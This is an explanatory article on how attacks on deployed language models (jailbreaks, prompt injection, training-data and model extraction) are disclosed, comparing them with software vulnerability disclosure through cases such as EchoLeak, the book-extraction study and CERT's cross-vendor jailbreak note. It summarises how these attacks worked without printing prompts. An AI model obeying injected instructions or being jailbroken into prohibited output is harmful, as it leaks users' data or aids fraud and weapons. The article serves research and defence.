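# Peer review and disclosure norms for publishing attacks on deployed language models

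## Attacks on deployed language models and the people who decide what is published

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. A deployed language model is one that the public or paying customers can use, either through a product such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface that other software calls. The vendor, the company that runs or sells the model, trains it to refuse certain requests and usually puts filters around it. Academics, independent researchers and hobbyists outside the company keep finding ways past these defences, and many of them write up what they find.

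A published attack helps the vendor repair the model, lets other researchers check the result, and gives customers information about the product they rely on. But the same paper can reach people who want the model to misbehave, so this research is dual use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The authors mostly decide how much of an attack becomes public, but vendors, preprint moderators, peer reviewers and conference chairs each have some say, at different stages and with quite different powers.

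### The main kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its vendor trained or configured it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaking in its taxonomy of AI attacks as an attack by the model's own user. The people at risk are therefore mostly outside the conversation, such as the target of a fraud or the victims of a weapon the user learned to build. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prohibited requests, and cite research by one of the pair that found tens to hundreds of these in two of four leading models.

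Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, such as a web page, that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. It is possible because a language model takes in its instructions and its reading matter through the same channel. The user is often the victim here, as NIST points out: an assistant that reads a planted page may pass the user's private information to whoever planted it. (NIST calls this the indirect form and keeps "direct prompt injection" for users who override the application developer's instructions themselves.)

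A training data extraction attack gets a model to reproduce text from its training data. This can harm people whose email addresses or phone numbers appear in that text, and writers whose books are reproduced. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered almost the entire text of two in-copyright books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although most of their experiments on in-copyright books yielded a tenth of the text or less.

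Attackers can try to steal a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, which vendors keep secret. NIST lists this attack as model extraction. An attacker sends many queries and works backwards from the answers. The theft directly harms the vendor, because competitors could learn what it paid to develop. Known attacks on commercial language models have had only partial results. NIST describes one that recovered a model's internal width and one of its layers.

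These categories overlap in practice. Ahmed and colleagues had to jailbreak two of their four target models to extract the books, while the other two needed no jailbreak. The categories also differ in how much a public warning helps. Someone exposed to prompt injection can disconnect the assistant from their email, but the target of a fraud written with the help of a jailbroken model may never have used that model and can do very little with a warning about it.

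### From discovery to proceedings

When researchers first discover an attack, only they know about it, and only they can slow the work down. They can test the attack on fewer systems or drop the project. A supervisor or a university ethics board may offer an opinion if consulted.

Next, the researcher may report the attack to the vendor. The custom in computer security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The vendor can always repair the model and ask for more time. It can also forbid publication if the researcher has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal what was found or reported.

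The book-extraction study is an example of notifying vendors before publication. Ahmed and colleagues found in August 2025 that their procedure worked. On 9 September they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and said they would wait 90 days before publishing, which gave the vendors time to act but no power to block publication. Three of the four acknowledged the message, and xAI is not listed among them. By late November Anthropic had dropped the affected model series from its Claude app. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ran out on 9 December, but the researchers published in January 2026.

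Many authors then post a preprint, a version of the paper released before or without peer review. Computer scientists usually post theirs on arXiv, an online repository. Its moderators check that a submission is a scholarly work in a subject the site covers, and they can hold or decline it, but they do not review its claims. According to the help page *Why is my submission on Hold?*, holds usually last under 48 hours. Once arXiv announces a paper, it is very hard to remove, because arXiv considers removal requests only when the submitter had no legal right to license the text.

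A conference's programme chairs run the selection and can reject a paper before anyone reviews it, so choosing a suitable venue matters. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main computer security conferences, invites papers on attacks including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model stealing, but warns that it will reject machine learning papers with no relevance to the security of wider systems.

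In the technical review that follows, volunteer reviewers judge whether the result is sound, new and important, and their recommendation largely decides whether the paper is published. How much they can change its content varies by conference. USENIX reviewers may accept a paper on condition that a shepherd checks the revisions and approves the final text, so a reviewer could in principle ask for more or less detail. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading security conference, has no conditional acceptances, so its reviewers accept a paper more or less as it stands. Any unresolved objections go into a short public note attached to the paper.

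An ethics review checks a paper for possible harms, separately from the technical review. Most papers never get one because someone has to raise a concern first. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, a reviewer or an area chair (who oversees a batch of papers) can flag a submission. Ethics reviewers then comment on it, but under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook only the programme chairs can reject it, in extreme cases. At the IEEE symposium, a research ethics committee examines flagged papers and may recommend that the chairs reject them.

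The proceedings, the conference's published volume, come last. The authors prepare the final text and can sometimes choose when it is published. USENIX set a submission deadline of 25 August 2026 for the first of its two reviewing rounds for 2027. It announces decisions on 3 December and publishes the papers after final versions arrive on 14 January 2027. Authors can request an embargo, which keeps a paper unpublished until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027, almost a year after submission. NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke a paper's status after publication if its authors broke the conference's code of ethics.

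### Preprints and the timing of review

About half the time, reviewers do not see an attack before the public does. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that posting a paper on arXiv is a form of public disclosure, as is publishing it in open proceedings. The major conferences, including USENIX, the IEEE symposium and NeurIPS, allow preprints. USENIX also lets authors describe vulnerabilities to vendors or the public during review. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for research on language technology, used to forbid authors to post or discuss preprints from a month before submission until the decision, but it dropped that rule in February 2024. ACL Rolling Review, its shared reviewing service, now lets authors post and discuss preprints under their own names at any time.

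Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026), in *The Double Bind*, matched 46,923 papers from ACL venues against arXiv. The share of papers made public before the submission deadline, and therefore before review, rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025.

Those figures cover language research in general, and there is some reason to think the rate for attack papers is higher. The count includes only papers that a venue eventually published, and Lent and colleagues observe that a substantial number of papers on attack methods sit in preprint archives and may never be peer reviewed. Pranav and colleagues also surveyed 75 researchers. In a group of fields that includes safety and alignment, 22% promoted their papers before submission, compared with 7% in a group centred on translation and less-resourced languages. The survey is small and measures the rate only indirectly, so it supports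 little more than a guess.

Even careful authors can easily publish an attack before a conference decides on their paper. Suppose a team submits to USENIX on the August deadline, reports the attack to the vendor the same day and waits 90 days. The wait ends on 23 November, ten days before the conference announces its decisions. The team can then post its preprint without breaking any rule or cutting the vendor's 90 days short.

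Conferences often review papers whose attacks are already public. If the chairs reject such a paper on ethical grounds, the authors lose a publication but the attack stays online. The reviewers may well know that it is there. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two computer science conferences held in 2021, and more than a third admitted to searching online for a paper they were assigned, which NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to do.

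Ethics review can still protect users when a preprint exists, because authors want their papers accepted and a rule they know about in advance can change what they do months earlier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, for instance, requires authors to notify affected vendors by the deadline for responding to reviewers, unless the chairs grant an exception. Review keeps its full effect on papers with no preprint, since reviewers read those before the public does.

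Through such papers, a handful of reviewers may learn of a flaw that nobody has reported. Lent and colleagues retell a dilemma from the security ethics literature in which a reviewer works for the company whose software has the flaw. Telling the employer would protect many users but break the confidentiality that the authors relied on when they submitted. Lent and colleagues note that the dilemma might never have arisen if the authors had planned from the start to notify the vendor.

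### The example paper

The example paper, an invented case, illustrates how these pressures interact. A university team finds one family of prompts that gets prohibited answers from three companies' chat models in 60% of attempts. Company A accepts reports from anyone, without an NDA. Company B accepts them only through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports on terms the company sets, including an NDA. Company C declares jailbreaks out of scope.

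The companies and the team are fictional, but the companies' terms are realistic. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account, Anthropic ran an open channel like company A's for jailbreaks that get one of its models to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran bounties with NDAs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

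The team has three decisions to make: whom to notify, when to publish and what to release.

Notification is harder when an attack affects more than one vendor. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a tool for reporting AI flaws, observes that universal vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers, so a single finding may call for several reports. A team that has to notify three companies might be able to report to the first immediately but have to sign an agreement before the second will accept a report. For the third, the team might have to write to a general address or look for a personal contact, with no assurance that anyone will read the message.

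The publication date is hard to set because the three companies will move at different speeds. If A repairs its model within two weeks and C never replies, a paper that waits for every fix may never appear, while one published after A's repair describes an attack that still works on C's model. A fixed deadline, like the 90 days in the book-extraction study, prevents an indefinite delay, but the team may then publish while some models are still vulnerable.

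The team can choose how much to release. It could report little more than the 60% figure, describe the family of prompts in general terms, or publish every prompt along with its code and the models' answers. Prompts, code and answers released so that others can check or reuse the work are called artifacts. The more the team releases, the easier it is for others to verify the result and to repeat the attack.

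Authors combine the three answers in different ways. Ahmed and colleagues notified every vendor, waited, and then described their procedure in full. The preprint *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but withholds the successful prompts and offers the full material to researchers on request. Its author notified no vendor, on the ground that the general strategies were already in the literature. That reasoning is only partly convincing, because a vendor may know a strategy without knowing which wordings succeed against its current model.

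The order of the example team's steps also matters. If the team signs company B's NDA first, it may need B's consent for the paper's timing and content. Depending on the NDA's wording, it may also need B's consent to tell A and C about the attack.

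## How computer security discloses software flaws

Computer security researchers faced the example team's three decisions long before language models existed. They have argued for decades about what to do with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its makers did not intend. The rules for publishing attacks on language models borrow heavily from their answers.

### From private reports to a compromise

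The simplest course is for the finder to tell only the vendor. Koch, Hartung and colleagues call this private disclosure in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*. It keeps the flaw from malicious outsiders, but the vendor can ignore the report, and someone else may then find the same flaw and use it. In full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes every detail. This forces the vendor to act, but attackers can use the flaw until the repair is ready.

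Both courses had followers by the 1990s. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US defence department's research agency responded by funding a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. The centre passed reports to vendors privately and published a warning later, usually when a patch (an update that repairs the flaw) was ready.

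Many researchers thought that vendors did nothing during this quiet period. From 1993, researchers could post their findings on Bugtraq, a public mailing list. Some posted full details there before any patch existed, occasionally with exploit code, a program that carries out the attack (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*).

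Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) developed as a compromise between the two approaches in this dispute. CERT/CC adopted a version of it in 2000, announcing that it would publish each flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed.

Many papers and conference rules call coordinated vulnerability disclosure "responsible disclosure", a name some researchers dislike because it implies that everyone else is irresponsible. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities, uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" more narrowly, for arrangements in which the vendor alone sets the publication date. Its researchers worked on those terms for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

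Academic security researchers have largely accepted the compromise. Koch and colleagues sampled 23 security papers published since 2018 and found that 16 reported a disclosure to someone responsible for the flaw. In privacy research, only 4 of 19 papers did.

### The steps of a coordinated disclosure

Two international standards cover the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor should receive reports from outsiders and publish advisories, which are public warnings about flaws. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor investigates and repairs a flaw internally. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts the second standard into a longer sequence that begins before the vendor knows about the flaw.

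The finder first identifies a possible flaw and tests it on either a dummy application or the real one. The finder then reproduces it, because a vendor can do little with an attack that worked only once. The finder writes down the setup and the exact steps, and may build a small demonstration, called a proof of concept.

It can be hard to identify who is responsible for a flaw. A flaw in a phone app may be in the developer's own code or in a component from a supplier. Koch and colleagues add two other possible recipients of a report, the app store that distributes the program and the government agency responsible for the market. Ideally, the finder sends the report to whoever can repair the flaw. If that company has no address for such reports or does not answer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can take the report and try to reach the company.

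The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgently to fix it. It then develops a fix, usually a patch, though it may also switch off the vulnerable feature for a time. The finder often stays involved at this stage, which is useful because the first patch may be incomplete or introduce another vulnerability, as Project Zero's researchers have found several times.

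Before publication, the flaw usually gets an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE started in 1999. MITRE assigns identifiers, as do many vendors and other organisations it has authorised. Each identifier includes a year and a number, as in CVE-2016-7613, a flaw in Apple's operating systems. Administrators can use the identifier to confirm that a vendor's advisory, a news story and a scanning tool's alert all concern the same flaw.

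At publication, the vendor issues its advisory and the finder can release a technical account. Users remain exposed until they install the patch, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor changed. Project Zero treats this as a reason to publish the details soon after a fix. Attackers will do the analysis anyway, but most defenders lack the resources to do it, and they need the details to check that the patch works and decide how quickly to install it.

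### Project Zero's deadlines

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. Its 90-day disclosure deadline became a reference point for the field, and the book-extraction study gave vendors the same period.

Project Zero's *90+30 policy* describes the rule the team followed from 2021 until November 2026. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. A patch on day 47, for example, led to publication on day 77. If there was no patch, the team published on day 90. A vendor that was nearly finished could ask for up to 14 more days, which moved publication to day 120. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

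In July 2025 Project Zero also began giving early public notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announced the vendor, the product and the date the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies before it reaches users' devices. A chipmaker may repair a driver well before phone manufacturers include the repair in their own updates, and the notice gives those manufacturers advance warning. Willis argued that the notice would not help attackers because it contains no technical details.

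Project Zero's current disclosure rule dates from 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will publish vulnerabilities 90 days after reporting them, even if there is no patch or the patch is recent. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero no longer allows extra time for installing patches or a 14-day grace period. It still treats flaws under active attack separately, and it may publish sooner if the vendor asks or if others have already made the details public.

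For now, the new rule gives fast vendors more time between patch and disclosure than the old one did. A vendor that patches on day 47 now has 43 days before the details appear, instead of 30, while one that patches on day 83 has only a week. If the second vendor still takes 83 days, from February its flaws will become public 23 days before it has a patch.

Many vendors will need to fix flaws faster. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 flaws that the team reported in 2026 and that vendors had fixed by 3 November. Vendors fixed only 19 of these within 30 days and took more than 60 days to fix 21. Six other flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

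### Meltdown, Spectre and flaws with many vendors

Deadlines are hardest to keep when one flaw affects many companies. Meltdown and Spectre, for example, were design flaws in processors from Intel and other makers. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast memory. A malicious program could use those traces to work out passwords and other data it was not allowed to read.

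Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Under its usual rule, it would have published the details at the end of August. But the fix required changes to operating systems, browsers, cloud services and the processors' internal code, so rival companies had to prepare their updates together and in secret. Google extended the deadline, and the companies eventually agreed on a disclosure date of 9 January 2018.

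The secret did not last that long. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders began to guess why they had been making large, poorly explained changes to how the system manages memory. Press reports appeared on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, 216 days after the first private report. Project Zero counts ten deadline extensions in 2,103 cases, and this was the longest.

The embargo had other weaknesses. Several research groups found one or both flaws independently during 2017, so attackers could have found them too. Intel later told members of the US Congress that it had not warned US-CERT, the government's response team, before the news broke. Some smaller cloud companies also learned of the flaws from the press and started their repairs late.

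Project Zero is wary of wide embargoes for similar reasons. It reports a flaw to whoever must develop the fix and by default refuses to share the report with other affected organisations, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Still, publication in August 2017 would have left a very large share of the world's computers with a known flaw and no fix. Silvanovich says the team will keep granting rare exceptions of this kind.

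Suppose the example team had found an ordinary software flaw in its three companies' products. It would normally report to all three at the same time, propose a single publication date and ask CERT/CC for help if company C stayed silent. Company A could finish its patch in two weeks but might have to hold it back so that nobody could learn of the flaw by studying it. A's customers would then wait longer for protection. If C replied that it did not intend to fix the flaw, the team would have a precedent for going public, because Project Zero's earlier rules allowed it to publish a report once the vendor had declined to issue a patch. That precedent involves only one vendor, though, and the team would still have to consider the customers of A and B.

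### Whether publicity makes vendors faster

The case for deadlines assumes that vendors repair flaws sooner when they expect publicity. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), is the best-known test of this assumption. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the site that hosted Bugtraq, to measure how long vendors took to release patches. Comparing public flaws with those still private, they estimated that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, if it had not already done so. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

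In a simpler analysis, The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, plotted the study's figures for 2001 to 2003 and found the opposite, that public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. Both results can be true if finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, since vendors fix those quickly whether or not they are public. The study's estimate then depends on how well the researchers adjusted for severity, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

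A deadline is also only a threat of publication, whereas the 2010 study measured what happened after publication. There are reasons to expect the threat to work. The 2006 paper by Arora and colleagues cites a study by Telang and Wattal in which software companies lost market value after disclosures. It also cites a theoretical analysis by Arora, Telang and Xu, which concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best for society and that a limited window can push vendors to deliver patches in time.

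Most of the direct evidence on deadlines comes from Project Zero, which has an interest in showing that they work. It reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period.

These figures have no comparison group, and vendors may have improved for other reasons. However, vendors fixed about an eighth of all the flaws in those two extra weeks, which suggests that many of them work to the deadline. If those vendors had worked at the same pace under a strict 90-day rule, Project Zero would have published 15% of the flaws before a patch existed, instead of 3%.

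Some of the gain may also have come from delaying other repairs. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines. Vendors also worried that a very short deadline under the new policy might lead them to fix Project Zero's findings before more severe flaws. A vendor's speed in fixing flaws with deadlines can therefore overstate the benefit to its users.

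### How soon attackers use published flaws

Publication also informs attackers, and researchers disagree about how much difference this makes. In a 2006 study, Arora and colleagues analyzed data from 14 honeypots, computers that researchers leave online for attackers to find. Honeypots have no legitimate visitors, so attacks on them are easy to identify. The data covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and they matched the traffic against known signatures of attacks on 328 vulnerabilities.

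Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until the flaws were published and then fell quickly. If a flaw was already public, a patch initially reduced attacks. But when a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped, presumably because attackers learned of the flaw from the patch, and then gradually declined.

On this evidence, publication is less dangerous than one might fear. But honeypots cannot detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and a skilled attacker with a secret flaw would probably save it for such a target. The sample of secret flaws was also small, falling from 38 at the start to 5 by the end.

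But a later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack compared with disclosure through more limited channels. Attacks also spread faster and reached more of the target population. According to a seminar summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks stayed the same because they both started and ended earlier. Users are still worse off if the early attacks arrive before the patch.

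Google's analysts measure the time between the release of a patch and the first known real-world attack that used the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024. For 2025, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

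That average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are a small minority. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck puts this at 1.4% of the number of CVEs. The company, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts from the day the CVE entry appeared:

| First evidence of exploitation | Share of the 495 flaws |
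|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 32% |
| More than a year later | 30% |

The first of these shares was 29% in 2025, so by this measure attackers are not exploiting flaws before publication any more often. They do seem to be exploiting the rest sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

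The right length for an embargo depends on when attackers start using the flaw, which nobody knows in advance. If attackers already know about the flaw, secrecy doesn't protect users from them, and a long embargo prolongs the danger. If they will start using it only after publication, users are much safer if they get a patch first.

### NDAs and AI-assisted bug finding

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works only if the finder is eventually free to publish, and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in bug bounties have weakened that freedom. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented the spread of these contracts in ordinary software security, before AI companies adopted them. Under the older custom, a finder accepted an embargo of a few months and could still warn other affected parties privately. An NDA without an end date lets the vendor leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely,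 which is what first drove researchers to full disclosure. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign one, especially when the company may not pay for the report. An embargo with a fixed end would also protect customers from the harm of an early leak, which is a fair concern for vendors.

AI has made long embargoes harder to justify. An embargo protects users only while few people know of the flaw, and language models have become good at finding flaws. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. Other people with similar tools, including criminals, are now more likely to find the same vulnerabilities. The volume also leaves the team little time to negotiate with vendors over each report, which is one reason for a rule without grace periods.

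Anthropic, which uses its models to search other organisations' software for flaws, has reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. The company says that it increasingly sees different parties find the same flaw. (The policy concerns flaws that Anthropic reports to others and does not cover jailbreaks of its own models.)

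The two organisations disagree about how long to withhold technical details after a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so any further silence gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before sharing full technical details. The better choice depends on how many attackers can do that analysis. If only well-equipped attackers can, waiting a month still protects users against the rest.

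Disclosure policies also treat severity differently. Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines because a severe flaw is no more likely than a mild one to be within an attacker's reach. That is true, but a severe flaw does more damage if an attacker finds it during the embargo, which seems a good reason to fix it first.

Shorter deadlines also carry risk. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unpatched flaw gave attackers little help, because turning one of its reports into a usable attack took substantial work. AI reduces that work. Vendors it consulted warned that an immediate cut would expose users while the vendors were still improving their processes, and that some companies might give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

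There is little sign so far that attackers are using the flaws AI has helped to find. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 CVEs discovered with AI tools. This is only weak reassurance, because the count covers only disclosed flaws and so leaves out any that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, must write the fixes on these shorter schedules. In April 2026 one of them, Jeremy Stanley, asked on a security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with AI, since others could presumably find them just as easily. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it depends on how hard the flaw was to find, since anyone can repeat a search that ran on a small home computer but few can repeat one that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Dahlman also pointed out that AI has helped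 people find flaws much more than it has helped them write secure code. Without an embargo, maintainers would face more interruptions and no less work, and the fixes would take longer.

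## Where language model attacks differ from software flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure assumes that a product has a definite flaw and that the vendor can reproduce it from a report. It assumes that one company is responsible and can produce a fix during the embargo, and that customers will then receive it. It also assumes that most people can roughly agree on how serious the flaw was. Ordinary software does not always meet these conditions, as Meltdown and Spectre showed. How well an attack on a language model meets them depends mostly on the type of attack.

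### EchoLeak, a case that fits

In January 2025, researchers at the security group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An outsider could obtain private data that Copilot had access to by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack was nicknamed EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral's case study of the same name describes how it got past several defences, including a Microsoft filter built to catch prompt injection.

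Microsoft handled the report much as a vendor handles an ordinary software flaw. It fixed Copilot on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything, according to Information Security Buzz. The flaw's public identifier, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public database, puts the flaw in a long-established class of injection weaknesses. It also includes a US government assessment from 14 June, which found no sign that attackers had used the flaw.

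Aim Labs reported the attack in January and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, so the repair took at least 90 days. But the process worked, with a private report, a fix and then publication.

EchoLeak fits CVD well because it exposed confidential data to an outsider, and the CVE programme defines a vulnerability by its harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The repair also did not require making the model impossible to mislead. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that such leaks need access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text and a way to send data out. Because all three are needed, a vendor can stop the leak by removing any one of them. Willison had already seen the same pattern in a dozen other products, so the weakness is common, but each leak occurs in a particular product whose vendor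 can close it.

### Whether there is a definite fault

Security researchers disagree about whether AI flaws need their own rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe two positions in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. The first is that these flaws are special because they exploit behaviour a model learned from data, not behaviour a programmer wrote. The second is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model.

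The second view works well for EchoLeak and for model extraction, since both expose confidential information. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A jailbroken model writes text in response to a request, as it was built to do, and the text is a failure only because the vendor's policy forbids it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction between a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, and an abuse risk, which is "often inherent to product features" and calls for protections that limit misuse at scale.

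Many companies accept reports of some attacks on language models but not others. Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among policies that took a position, 90% accepted reports of model extraction and 71% accepted prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks.

The finder and the vendor can disagree about whether a jailbreak has taken place. It is much easier to settle whether an email made an assistant send out a private document. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and an AI hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

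Training data extraction is a clearer fault in some cases than in others. The breach of confidentiality is fairly clear when a model reveals a private phone number, but courts may have to decide whether reproducing a novel is a fault. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, now under appeal, that both the text memorised in a model and the text it produces can be infringing copies. In the two US cases decided when they wrote, the courts found that training on books can be fair use, within limits, but the plaintiffs had not shown that anyone could extract much of their work.

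### Reproducing an attack when outputs vary

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and a prohibited answer on the next. Some software bugs are intermittent too, but for language models such variation is normal.

A vendor's chance of reproducing an attack depends on the attack's success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The example team's prompts work 60% of the time, so a vendor that tries one five times has a 99% chance of seeing it succeed. If an attack works only once in 250 attempts, a vendor that tries it 100 times has about a one in three chance of seeing it work, and could reasonably conclude after 100 failures that the report was wrong.

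Attacks on language models vary widely in how often they succeed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could take control of a user's session. It worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 jailbreak attempts before Claude 3.7 Sonnet began reproducing a Harry Potter book, but they then extracted nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and refused to continue after the first chapter, so they obtained only 4% of the book. An attacker can afford to automate thousands of attempts, so an attack with a low success rate can still do harm. A report should therefore give the number of attempts, along with the model version, the settings and the date.

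Randomness also makes a fix harder to confirm. With most software patches, a tester can run the old attack once and see that it fails. With a language model, the tester has to run it many times. By a common statistical rule of thumb, n failures in a row give 95% confidence that an attack's true success rate is below about 3/n. The example team would therefore need about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that company A had cut the rate from 60% to under 1%.

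The vendor must also check that the output is what it appears to be, because language models can generate false information. This check is straightforward for extraction attacks. Ahmed and colleagues compared the models' output with the published books and counted only long passages that matched almost word for word, and a vendor can compare stolen parameters with its own. Weapon instructions produced by a jailbreak are harder to check, because only a specialist can tell whether they would work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent body to ask outside experts to check such outputs.

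### VU#667211 and flaws with several vendors

EchoLeak affected one company's product, but a jailbreak often works on the models of several competitors. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center handled two such jailbreaks through its normal process and published them as vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

David Kuzsmar reported the first jailbreak and named it "Inception". It affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which affected all of these except Meta AI. Both could get a service to produce prohibited material, such as content on weapons and illegal drugs, phishing emails or malicious code. Almost identical wording worked on every affected service. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. Its note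 outlines how each jailbreak works but does not print the prompts.

CERT/CC contacted seven companies over about a month and published on 25 April:

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

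DeepSeek's reply dealt mainly with whether anything had leaked. The report included what looked like the model's internal parameters and its system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), but DeepSeek said the model had invented both. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, though it promised to keep improving the model's protections.

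This distinction is reasonable if a vulnerability has to involve a breach of confidentiality, but a phishing email harms its target just as much when the model's system prompt stays secret.

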